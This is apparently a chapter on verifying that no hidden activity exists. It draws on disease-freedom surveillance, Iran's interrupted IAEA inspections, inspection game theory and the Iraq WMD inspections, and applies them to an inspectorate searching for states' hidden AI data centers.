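The chance of detecting an infection depends on how common it is, so analysts have to choose a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection they want to detect. If one Australian in 100,000 had polio (about 200 people), the system would have had an 8.2% chance of detecting it in a given month. At one in a million, the chance would have been 0.9%.

In this method, "free" means that infection is below the design prevalence. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a retrospective study of wild polio elimination in Nigeria, uses this definition. The design prevalence therefore serves the same purpose as the size threshold in an AI agreement.

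Analysts then update the probability of infection after each clean month, using the formula for a null result. Before the next month they discount the old evidence:

next prior = posterior + r − posterior × r

Here r is the chance that the infection enters the country and becomes established. Watkins and colleagues set it at about 1 in 360 a month, because Australia had detected one imported case in 30 years. They started from a 50% chance that the country was free of the infection. The table gives their median results for this probability. The last column shows what it would have been if Australia had met the World Health Organization's targets for reporting cases and collecting samples.

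| Years without a case | 1 in 100,000 infected | 1 in a million infected | 1 in 100,000, WHO targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2% | 51.4% | 95.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 56.5% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 61.9% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 97.8% | 69.3% | 99.4% |

Without discounting old evidence, ten clean years would have brought the first column to about 99.997%. With discounting, it levels off at 97.8%, and another ten clean years would not raise it further. Meeting the WHO targets would have raised the monthly sensitivity from 8.2% to 23.8% and the ceiling to 99.4%. Watkins and colleagues derived the same r/d rule for where the probability settles.

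At one infection in a million, the pessimistic end of the range falls from 49% after six months to 25% after 20 years, even though every test in the calculation is negative. In those simulations, the chance of detecting an infection is too low for negative results to offset the risk of new infections.

### What the method leaves to judgment

The choice of design prevalence can change the answer a lot. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, applied the method to a fox tapeworm that can kill people. Sweden, Finland and Norway wanted to keep requiring worm treatment for imported pets, and had to show that they did not already have the parasite. After ten years of clean results, the calculated probability that Sweden was free of the parasite was 99%, assuming that an infected country would have it in at least 1% of its foxes, but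 only 54% assuming at least 0.05%.

The drop is due to sample sizes. Sweden examined about 300 foxes in a typical year. If the test detects 90% of infected animals, examining 300 foxes has a 93% chance of finding the parasite when 1% of foxes carry it, but only a 13% chance when 0.05% do.

Finland stayed at 98% even at the lower figure because its biologists had also dissected almost 20,000 voles and lemmings, which the parasite infects before it reaches foxes. That evidence did not depend on how many foxes were infected. In Sweden, amateurs had dissected only 3,000 rodents, and Wahlström and colleagues assumed that the amateurs would notice a tenth as many infections.

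Sweden found its first infected fox in early 2011, the same winter the study came out. Later testing suggested that only about one fox in a thousand had the parasite. The 99% figure could still have been right, because it referred to an infection at least ten times as common. But an official who shortened it to "Sweden is 99% certain to be free" would have claimed much more than the calculation supported.

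The chance of a new infection is also often a guess. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* reports on 22 years of surveillance of an island's koalas. At a design prevalence of 1%, the probability of freedom from infection is 96.5% if the infection has a 1% chance of arriving each year, and 38.9% if the chance is 20%. At a design prevalence of 5%, the same change lowers the probability only from 99.9% to 96.7%. Surveillance is more likely to detect an infection at the higher prevalence, so the result depends less on the guess.

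*Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, on a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, initially used 1% and 5% for the annual chance of a new introduction. The disease then reappeared in Georgia in March 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak. This is consistent with the 5% figure, which gives about a 34% chance of a new introduction within eight years, while the 1% figure gives only 8%.

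An AI inspectorate could copy most of this method, including publishing every assumption so that others can change it. But it would have much less evidence for choosing r, because it would have no past cases and a state's decision to cheat may depend on a new leader or a crisis. Unlike tapeworms, a state may also try to avoid the places that inspectors check.

### Iran since June 2025

Nuclear inspectors visited Iran's declared sites regularly until June 13, 2025, when Israel began to bomb some of them. The United States bombed three on June 22. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on July 2. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for new inspections in September, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according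 to the IAEA (2025). Iran declared on November 20 that the agreement was no longer valid.

Inspections stopped again after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Since then, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Bushehr was the only place they inspected in the quarter before the IAEA's board met on November 19. Ten days later, Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reported that Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's nuclear program, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes.

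The main worry is a stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. The agency estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms when the bombing began. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have been unable to do so for almost 18 months. The agency describes this as having lost "continuity of knowledge" about the material (Al-Monitor, 2026).

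Even a low monthly risk adds up over such a long gap. If there was a 1% chance each month that someone moved part of the stock to a secret site, the probability that this has happened by now is about 17%. At 5% a month, it is 60%. These rates are invented, and the real rate probably rose sharply after the bombing, because Iran then had an obvious reason to move whatever survived.

Inspections at Bushehr barely lower that probability. The reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, and nobody would expect to find the missing uranium there. Inspectors could visit every quarter for ten years without learning where it is.

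Satellite images have not made up for the missing inspections. In them, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium, but it couldn't tell what the vehicles carried. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to see the plant on the day the bombing started.

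Assurance about secret sites began to weaken much earlier, in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. The IAEA has also been unable to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since then. It says it can't give credible assurance about undeclared activities until Iran applies the protocol again.

If inspectors returned and found all 440.9 kilograms, they would know at once that nobody had diverted it, however long they had been away. Accounting for centrifuges would take longer, because they have no reliable count to start from and don't know how many Iran has made since 2021. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty after a long interruption. It could recount the chips at declared sites in a few weeks, but it would find it very hard to fill a gap of several years in its records of new chips.

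Unlike a clean inspection, a refused one gives the verifier no reason to lower the probability of a hidden site, and may be a reason to raise it. In Iran's case, refusal is probably only weak evidence of something hidden, because a country that expects more air strikes has another reason to keep the condition and contents of its sites secret.

### Making another inspection worthwhile

After many clean inspections, switching to a different method can lower the probability much more than repeating the same one. In the example with 20% of sites out of reach, an eleventh clean inspection of the same kind would lower the probability by about 0.0003 percentage points. A clean search by a new method with a 20% chance of finding the sites that the inspectors can't reach would lower it from 2.2% to 1.7%, a drop more than a thousand times as large. A verifier with ten years of clean satellite searches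 might therefore gain more from a mediocre network of informants than from a better satellite.

The new method has to fail for different reasons than the first. Infrared and ordinary cameras are different sensors, but both would miss a data center in a deep mine that pipes its heat into a lake. Chip purchases or a contractor who talks could still reveal that site. Before paying for a second method, a verifier could ask its red team whether the best disguise against the first would also work against the second.

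Going to new places can help even more. Suppose inspectors always recognize a data center but can visit only half of the possible buildings each year. If they visit the same half every year, the first clean inspection lowers a 10% prior to 5.3%, and the next nine can only detect new projects in those buildings. If they visit the other half in the second year, and nobody has moved or built anything in the meantime, the probability falls to zero, which is a larger drop than the first inspection produced.

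Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, helps officials choose new places to look for tuberculosis in wild possums. Pigs can catch the disease from possums, so testing a pig gives evidence about the land it has roamed. Testing ten pigs can give a better than 50% chance of detecting the disease across most of a 9,000-hectare area. Combining these results with other surveys produces a map of where confidence is lowest, and officials can survey there next. An AI inspectorate could keep a similar map, with the date of the last visit to each building.

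Advance notice can make every inspection fail for the same reason. If a month's warning always gives the owner time to remove the chips, ten clean announced inspections leave a 10% prior at 10%. A single clean unannounced inspection would lower it to 5.3% if it had a 50% chance of finding chips that were there.

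## When the hider responds to the search

A state that knows when inspectors are coming can empty a building before they arrive, but if it also knows how they search, it can respond much earlier by choosing a hiding place where the search is weak. The methods for dividing effort over a search area treat the object's location as random, so they can greatly overstate the chance of finding a data center whose owner chose the location. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what someone else decides, gives an estimate of that chance that still holds when the owner knows the search plan.

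### A hiding game with two sites

Suppose a state can hide a data center at site A, where a search has a 90% chance of finding it, or at site B, where the chance is 30%. The verifier can search only one site. If the state chose its site by tossing a coin, the verifier should search A, which gives a 45% chance of finding the data center. But a state that expects this will hide at B, and the chance drops to zero. Always searching B fails in the same way, because the state would then use A.

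The verifier can do better by choosing at random. If it searches A with probability x, it finds a data center at A with probability 0.9x and one at B with probability 0.3(1 − x). The state will pick whichever site has the lower figure, so the verifier should make them equal:

0.9x = 0.3(1 − x)

The solution is x = 1/4. The verifier searches A a quarter of the time and B three-quarters of the time, and its detection probability is 22.5% wherever the state hides.

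| Verifier's plan | Detection if the site is at A | Detection if the site is at B | Detection if the state knows the plan | A 10% prior after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search A | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Toss a coin | 45% | 15% | 15% | 8.6% |
| A 25%, B 75% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 7.9% |
| Always search B | 0% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

The state also has a best plan. If it hides the data center at A with probability y, a search of A succeeds with probability 0.9y and a search of B with probability 0.3(1 − y). These probabilities are equal when y is also 1/4. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own plan, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

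At this equilibrium, a failed search lowers a 10% prior to 7.9%, whichever site the verifier searched. After a failed search of A, an analyst who considered only the 90% detection rate there would report 1.1%, which is too low because a state hiding a data center would probably put it at B.

With more sites, the detection probability at equilibrium is:

1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₙ)

This figure depends most on the site where detection is least likely. Raising detection at A from 90% to 100% increases the figure only from 22.5% to 23.1%, while raising detection at B from 30% to 40% increases it to 27.7%. If the state finds a third hiding place where searches succeed 5% of the time, the figure drops to 4.1%, because the verifier then has to make 82% of its searches there.

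If the verifier can keep searching, the game changes slightly because the verifier's aim is to find the site quickly. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) describes a reasonable plan for the hider: choose each site with probability proportional to the time a search there takes divided by the chance that it would find the data center if it were there. If searches take equally long, this is again 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) explains that this plan makes the sites equally attractive for the first search, though it is the hider's best plan only in some cases. If the first search is at B and fails, the chance that the data center is there falls from 75% to 68%, and A becomes the better place to look next. When all sites are equally hard to search, both sides should choose at random, according to *A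 review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025).

Sometimes the verifier can divide its effort rather than search only one place. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers an inspectorate that watches two states and may miss violations in either. If each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, the inspectorate should spread its effort over both. If each extra unit adds more, it should put everything into one state chosen at random. For example, suppose full effort detects 60% of violations, so that choosing a state at random gives a 30% chance of detecting any given violation. If half the effort detects 40%, splitting it is better. If half the effort detects only 10%, perhaps because a small team can't cover a large site, choosing at random is better.

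### When cheating stops paying

A verifier would rather prevent a hidden data center than find one. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection plan as one that leads a state to comply even though it has an interest in cheating.

Let G be what a state gains from a project that stays hidden, and L what it loses if the verifier catches it, both compared with complying. If the detection probability is D, the state can expect to gain:

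(1 − D)G − DL

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when:

D > G / (G + L)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for arms control treaties in general, and Parshall applies it to hidden AI chips. If G is 4 and L is 12, the detection probability must exceed 25%. The 22.5% in the two-site game is not enough, because the state can still expect to gain 0.4.

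The verifier could close that gap by raising detection at site B from 30% to 35%, which brings overall detection to 25.2%. Perfect detection at A would not close it. Harsher penalties would also work, since a loss of 14 lowers the required detection rate to 22.2%, but they could make some states less willing to sign. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an essay on global AI governance, argues that an agreement should cover as much advanced AI as possible and that its members should gain more from complying than from secretly cheating.

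A 25% chance of finding a hidden network is low compared with the 95% that Parshall uses for most of his calculations, and with random inspections it takes only about a tenth as many visits. The higher target makes sense if the gain could be very large. A 90% chance deters a state whose gain is up to 9 times its loss, and a 99% chance deters one whose gain is up to 99 times its loss. In Parshall's pessimistic case for a training run of 10^26 operations, moving from 90% to 99% raises the number of inspections from about 5,350 to 9,780 a year, so less than twice as many inspections deter a state whose gain is 11 times as large relative to its loss.

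### Three inspections a year or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The year before, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) had analyzed how inspectors should use a small, fixed number of inspections when they can examine only some of the items from an assembly line or some of the seismic events under a test ban.

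A state can count the visits and wait until inspectors have used them up. Suppose inspectors can make one visit in two months, and a state needs one month to move chips to a hidden site. The visit catches the state only if it happens in the month of the move. The payoffs are again 4 and 12.

If the visit comes in the first month with probability p, a state that cheats in that month can expect 4(1 − p) − 12p, or 4 − 16p. A state that waits can cheat safely in the second month if the visit has already happened, and otherwise it complies and gets nothing, so waiting is worth 4p on average. Inspectors should set p to 1/5, which makes the two options equal. They then save the visit for the second month 80% of the time, and the state can still expect to gain 0.8.

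von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the general problem of m visits over n periods. For a state that plans one violation, the expected gain as a share of G is:

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0)(L/G)ᵐ + C(n, 1)(L/G)ᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)]

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The table applies the formula to a year of 12 monthly periods.

| Visits a year | Share of G the state can expect | Expected gain if G is 4 |
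|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.4% | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.5% | 0.02 |

With these invented payoffs, going from three visits to seven reduces the temptation about sixtyfold, so four extra visits can matter a great deal when the other side keeps count. This doesn't prove that Washington was right in 1963, since a nuclear test leaves traces that inspectors can look for afterward.

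A treaty could avoid the problem by fixing the frequency of inspections instead of their number, as von Stengel suggests. If inspectors drew lots each month for a 25% chance of a visit, they would make three visits a year on average. The state could never know that the visits had run out, and its expected gain would be zero. In return, it would have to accept six or more visits in about one year in 18.

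### Announcing the plan

Inspectors also do better if they announce their random plan and commit to it. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed this in 1966 for a version of Dresher's game in which a caught violation is bad for both sides, because the inspectors would have preferred no violation.

Without a commitment, inspectors who believe a state is complying would rather save their visit for later. The state knows this and is tempted to cheat. In the two-month example, suppose the inspectorate considers a caught violation half as bad as an uncaught one. The state then cheats in the first month two-thirds of the time at equilibrium, because if it cheated less often, inspectors would never use their visit that early.

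If the inspectorate instead publicly commits to a 1/5 chance of a first-month visit, the state has nothing to gain by cheating in that month. It complies while a visit remains and cheats only if inspectors have already used their visit, which happens 20% of the time. The inspection probabilities are the same as before. The announcement helps because inspectors can no longer change their minds when they expect compliance. At exactly 1/5 the state does equally well by cheating or complying, so a cautious inspectorate would announce a slightly higher chance.

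False alarms make it more important for the inspectorate to commit to an inspection plan. Avenhaus shows that if false alarms harm both sides, honest behavior by the state is not an equilibrium without such a commitment. Inspecting an honest state would produce only false alarms, so the inspectorate would prefer not to inspect. It can still get the state to comply by credibly announcing its plan in advance.

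The state must be able to check that the draw is random, for example by watching a device that both sides have tested. But it should not learn the result in advance.

### Payoffs for several routes

The two-site game treats every hiding place as equally valuable to the state. Listner and colleagues drop that assumption in their model of nuclear safeguards. They add up the grades for difficulty, time and cost along each route to weapons material to get a path length, l. A successful violation by route i is then worth:

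dᵢ = (length of the shortest route) / lᵢ

The most attractive route is therefore worth 1, and a route twice as long is worth 0.5. The other payoffs are:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | State 0, inspectorate 0 | State −f, inspectorate −e |
| State cheats by route i | State dᵢ, inspectorate −c | State −b, inspectorate −a |

An undetected violation is the worst outcome for the inspectorate, followed by a detected violation and then a false alarm. For the state, getting caught is worse than a false alarm. If α is the false alarm rate, the state prefers to comply when the detection probability on every route satisfies:

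D > (dᵢ + fα) / (dᵢ + b)

For a hidden data center, suppose b is 3 and there are no false alarms. The path lengths are invented.

| Route | Path length | Gain if undetected | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing factory | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Remote site with its own power | 5 | 0.8 | 21% |
| Underground | 8 | 0.5 | 14% |

The verifier therefore doesn't need to be equally good at searching everywhere, because the cost and delay of building underground already discourage the state from hiding a data center there. False alarms make compliance slightly less attractive, because honest states also get into trouble. If a false alarm lowers the state's payoff by 1 and happens 10% of the time, the detection probability needed to deter the state from using the factory rises from 25% to 27.5%.

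Listner and colleagues use a computer algorithm to find an equilibrium and then rate the whole inspection plan. They set c to 1 and define effectiveness as 100% plus the inspectorate's payoff. If a is 0.5, the two-site search with its 22.5% detection probability scores about 11%, because the state cheats and usually escapes detection. If detection at site B is raised to 35%, the state complies and the score rises to 100%. A real inspectorate should not expect such a sudden improvement, because it depends on both sides knowing exactly how likely detection must be to deter cheating.

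The gains are also only relative. The easiest route is worth 1 to every state, however much it wants a bomb, so analysts have to use b to represent differences in motivation. The model is probably more useful for comparing routes within a country than for judging whether that country will cheat.

### A deterrent that would usually miss

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that agree to restrain AI development. If monitoring finds a secret project at an average rate m, and discovery counts only within a window of length w, the chance of catching the project in time is 1 − exp(−mw). In the paper's example, a 32% chance is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. At that chance, discovery would take about 31 months on average, which implies a window of about a year.

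But if a country cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the verifier would have to find projects about six times as fast, in roughly five months on average. A government could accept the weaker system if it trusts deterrence, but should insist on the stronger one if it wants protection against an undeterred opponent.

The stronger system may be too burdensome. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that neither country will accept verification if the burden on it outweighs what it gains from cooperating. Even good verification doesn't guarantee cooperation, because racing remains an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to race, neither gains by holding back alone.

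### Deterred states and confident cheaters

Deterrence has two opposite effects on how an analyst should interpret a failed search. A search good enough to deter most states lowers the probability of a hidden data center before the search begins. But a state that cheats anyway probably believes it can evade the search, and may well be right, so it is more likely to be missed than a typical state would be if it cheated.

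Suppose that out of 1,000 similar states, 100 would build a hidden data center if nobody searched. Half of those 100 have a good disguise. A search would have a 20% chance of finding a data center with a good disguise and a 90% chance of finding one without. The verifier announces the search, and every state knows how good its own disguise is.

With the bar at 25%, the 50 states with poor disguises give up and the 50 with good ones go ahead. The search finds ten of their data centers and misses 40. Of the 990 null results, 40 come from states with a hidden data center, so the posterior is 4.0%. The table shows what analysts would report if they allowed for only some of this.

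| What the analyst allows for | Prior | Detection probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 10% | 55% | 4.8% |
| Deterrence only | 5% | 55% | 2.3% |
| Confident cheaters only | 10% | 20% | 8.2% |
| Both | 5% | 20% | 4.0% |

In this example, correcting for only one effect gives a worse estimate than ignoring both. Most of the drop in probability comes from deterrence, which lowers it from 10% to 5%, while the failed search lowers it by only one more percentage point.

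An analyst should avoid counting deterrence twice. A prior based on how often states have broken nuclear agreements already reflects the deterrent effect of nuclear inspections, so the analyst should lower it further for deterrence only if AI inspections are likely to deter more than nuclear inspections did.

If states judge their chances correctly, the deterrence condition also limits how much finding nothing can lower the probability of a hidden data center. No state would cheat if its detection probability were above G/(G + L), so actual cheaters can't have a higher detection probability than that. With a threshold of 25%, finding nothing can't lower a 10% prior below 7.7%, however well the search performs in tests. This limit applies to all the searches combined that a project faces before the state gains from it, so repeating the search doesn't remove the limit. A state with much more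 to gain would accept a higher risk of discovery. Finding nothing in such a state could therefore be stronger evidence, but the prior should also be higher.

Avenhaus describes what may be the same selection effect among passengers on Munich's public transport. In his model, fines exactly cover the cost of ticket inspections at equilibrium, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One of his explanations is that regular fare dodgers often recognize the inspectors before a check. He also mentions differences in when and how often people travel, so the shortfall doesn't measure the selection effect alone.

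Allison and Herzog expect states to behave similarly with nuclear weapons. When states think concealment is outpacing detection, they are more likely to build in secret. When detection is strong, they tend to stay within the law and develop skills they could use later. A sudden improvement in detection could make a state with a secret program pause, abandon it or rush to finish. A verifier that introduces a much better search should therefore watch for a rush to finish as well as for new projects.

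### Limits of the game

The bar for deterrence depends on payoffs that nobody outside the government can measure. If G ranges from 2 to 20 and L from 6 to 20, the bar could be anywhere from 9% to 77%. The state's leaders will act on their own estimates of these payoffs, and if they think advanced AI will decide the balance of power, they may see a gain so large that no realistic search would deter them.

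Leaders can also misjudge the search. Suppose that ten of the 50 states with poor disguises overestimate their disguises and build anyway. The number of hidden data centers rises from 50 to 60, but the search finds nine of the extra ten, so the posterior rises only from 4.0% to 4.2%. Overconfidence therefore weakens deterrence much more than it weakens the evidence from a failed search. It is more worrying if the verifier believes that a disguise is poor when the state knows that it is good.

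A verifier has to reveal something about its search to influence what leaders believe and deter them, but describing the search in detail would teach states how to evade it. Announcing how often inspections take place, and the results of trials on disguised sites, would probably deter states without revealing which clues exposed the sites.

Finally, L is a real loss only if someone imposes it. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in 1993, and the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. If other governments punish a detected violation with probability s, and the state otherwise keeps its gain, the condition becomes:

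D × s > G / (G + L)

Suppose a state is deterred only if its chance of being caught and punished exceeds 25%. If half of detected states are punished, the detection probability has to exceed 50% to deter. If fewer than 25% are punished, even a perfect search doesn't deter. In the example with 1,000 states, all 100 that want a hidden data center would then go ahead, including those with poor disguises. The prior would stay at 10% and the average detection probability would be 55%, so the correct posterior would be 4.8%. The analyst who ignored the states' reactions reported the same figure.

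## Iraq: inspectors found nothing and were not believed

Governments have given failed searches of Iraq both too much weight and too little. During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and found them in order, while Iraq ran a secret weapons program alongside them. In 2002 and 2003, inspectors searched hundreds of Iraqi sites for banned weapons and found almost nothing. The American and British governments were still convinced that the weapons were there, and they invaded.

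### The opposite mistake before 1991

The clean inspections of the 1980s were very weak evidence about secret sites. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's official investigation of the war, that inspectors could not go to places a state had not declared. They therefore had almost no chance of detecting a program in other buildings, and finding nothing should have barely lowered the probability that one existed.

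American intelligence agencies also gave too much weight to a lack of evidence. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. The *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the presidential WMD Commission's report on the later intelligence failure, calls this discovery humbling and a major influence on American assessments from then on.

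Iraq soon gave people more reasons to distrust it. The UN ordered it to declare its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check the biological and chemical ones. Until UNSCOM uncovered its biological weapons program in 1995, Iraq denied having had one. Iraq had also destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inviting the inspectors, so nobody else could confirm how much was gone.

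Many people correctly concluded that inspectors could miss an entire weapons program for four years. But inspectors found no biological weapons in those years partly because Iraq had already destroyed most of them.

### Four months of inspections

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998. In October 2002, when Iraq still had no inspectors, the US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. They concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them, and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. Most of the agencies also thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could have a bomb by the end of the decade.

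Inspectors returned on November 27. Blix now led UNMOVIC, the UN body that had replaced UNSCOM, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA, which handled the nuclear inspections. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the totals up to the inspectors' withdrawal on March 18, 2003.

| | Inspections | Sites | Sites nobody had inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC | 731 | 411 | 88 |
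| IAEA | 237 | 148 | 27 |

In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) reported that his teams had arrived without notice every time and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. They had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. But an Iraqi document suggested that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned the Security Council not to jump to the conclusion that the agent still existed, though he couldn't rule that out.

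ElBaradei could say more in his March 7 statement for the IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. He reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. His inspectors had also found innocent explanations for some of the main evidence against Iraq. American analysts believed that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges, but design documents, purchase records and interviews all indicated that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. Iraq's industry had also decayed badly at most sites over the previous four years, which made a secret program less likely.

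UNMOVIC inspectors found 231 illegal missile engines and supervised the destruction of dozens of missiles that could fly farther than the UN allowed. Iraq had declared the missiles itself, so they are weak evidence that inspectors could find what Iraq wanted to hide, though the engines are somewhat better evidence.

After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. It reported in September 2004 that Iraq had possessed no chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted any of its programs, according to Arms Control Today. The WMD Commission concluded that American intelligence had got almost nothing right except that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the range limit.

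### How an analyst could still believe in the weapons

Five days before the inspectors left, the US Congressional Research Service (2003) suggested that judgments of Iraq's compliance might depend less on evidence than on assumptions about how effective inspections were. The formula for a null result shows how much those assumptions matter. The table gives the probability that Iraq had banned weapons after a campaign that found none.

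| Prior | Inspectors had a 10% chance of finding them | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |

Someone who was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and who gave the inspectors an 80% chance of finding them if they existed, should have been 64% sure after the search failed. Someone who was equally sure at the start but gave the inspectors only a 10% chance would have ended at 89%, and could consistently have dismissed four months of inspections. For someone who started at 90%, the failed search would have made the weapons less likely than not only if the inspectors had more than an 89% chance of finding them.

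The formula also helps explain why most people did believe the Iraq Survey Group when it found nothing. The group worked in an occupied country, where it could question scientists who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein. If it had a 99% chance of finding any weapons that existed, finding none would have lowered even the skeptic's 89% to about 7%.

But no single detection probability fits every kind of weapon. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that nuclear programs were the easiest to uncover, because inspectors can use each part they find to work out what else to look for, and that biological programs were probably the hardest. Chemical weapons are easy to store. The 500 tons in the American estimate would have fitted into about 20 road tankers, and Iraq is slightly larger than California. The next table uses invented numbers to show how these differences could affect the conclusions.

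| Claim | Prior | Chance that inspectors would find it | Probability after they found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active nuclear program | 70% | 80% | 32% |
| Chemical weapons | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Biological weapons | 90% | 20% | 88% |

A government could therefore reasonably drop its claim about the nuclear program while still worrying about anthrax. But officials tended to treat the different weapons as one subject. Blix warned Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that it would be absurd to invade and find very little. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear that Saddam had "reconstituted his WMD programme". The Iraq Inquiry quotes both men.

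### Failed searches as proof of concealment

Low confidence in the inspectors could justify ignoring their failure to find weapons, but some analysts treated that failure as evidence that the weapons existed. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) quotes a CIA memo about Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories: "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

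This is partly true. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 45% chance that Iraq has well-hidden weapons, which inspectors have a 10% chance of finding, a 45% chance that it has badly hidden ones, which they have a 90% chance of finding, and a 10% chance that it has none.

| | Before the search | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Well-hidden weapons | 45% | 74% |
| Badly hidden weapons | 45% | 8% |
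| No weapons | 10% | 18% |

The failed search makes well-hidden weapons much more likely, as the memo implied. But it lowers the total probability of weapons from 90% to 82%, and no failed search could have raised it. The memo covered how well Iraq had hidden the laboratories but left out the possibility that there weren't any.

Analysts treated Iraq's behavior in the same way. They saw its obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt, and when Saddam accepted new inspections in fall 2002, they thought he did so partly because he was confident he could hide the weapons. If refusing inspections makes weapons more likely, accepting them must make weapons at least slightly less likely. Otherwise the analyst has decided to become more suspicious before knowing what Iraq will do.

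The aluminum tubes are probably the clearest example. They had the same dimensions and material as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory "that almost could not be disproved".

Iraq's attempts to comply could also look like guilt. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the Security Council an intercepted order to remove references to "nerve agents", as evidence that Iraq was hiding such weapons. A Pentagon study of captured records later found that Powell had misread the order, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. Jervis thinks the Iraqis were trying to show that they had abandoned their programs. A government might give such an order whether it was getting rid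 of old weapons or hiding new ones, so the order was weak evidence either way.

By Jervis's account, the American and British agencies never asked what evidence would suggest that Iraq had no programs rather than hidden ones. They could have looked for several things. A country building centrifuges needs many parts besides tubes, but nobody had evidence that Iraq was trying to buy the other parts. Mobile germ laboratories should have had safety equipment with them. Iraqi scientists abroad might have heard of a revived program, but a major effort to question them produced nothing.

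Little of this negative evidence reached the people who wrote the estimates. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons, but they seldom reported that a well-placed source had seen nothing. Jervis contrasts this request with British intelligence in the Second World War, which worded its questions about a suspected German weapon neutrally so that agents wouldn't know what answer it expected.

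A verifier looking for hidden data centers could avoid some of these mistakes by writing down its expectations before each search. For example, it might record a 60% probability that a site exists, a 70% chance that the search will find the site if it does exist, and the 31% probability it will therefore adopt if the search finds nothing. Analysts could still argue afterward that the search had gone badly, but they would have to explain what had gone wrong.

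### Tips that led nowhere

Inspectors had good reason to take intelligence tips seriously because, as Blix recalled, tips from a government had helped expose important parts of Iraq's nuclear program in 1991. He told reporters that in 2002 and 2003 inspectors had gone to many sites suggested by intelligence services but had found something at only three, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction (Los Angeles Times, 2003). In remarks published by the IAEA, he said the finds were a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads.

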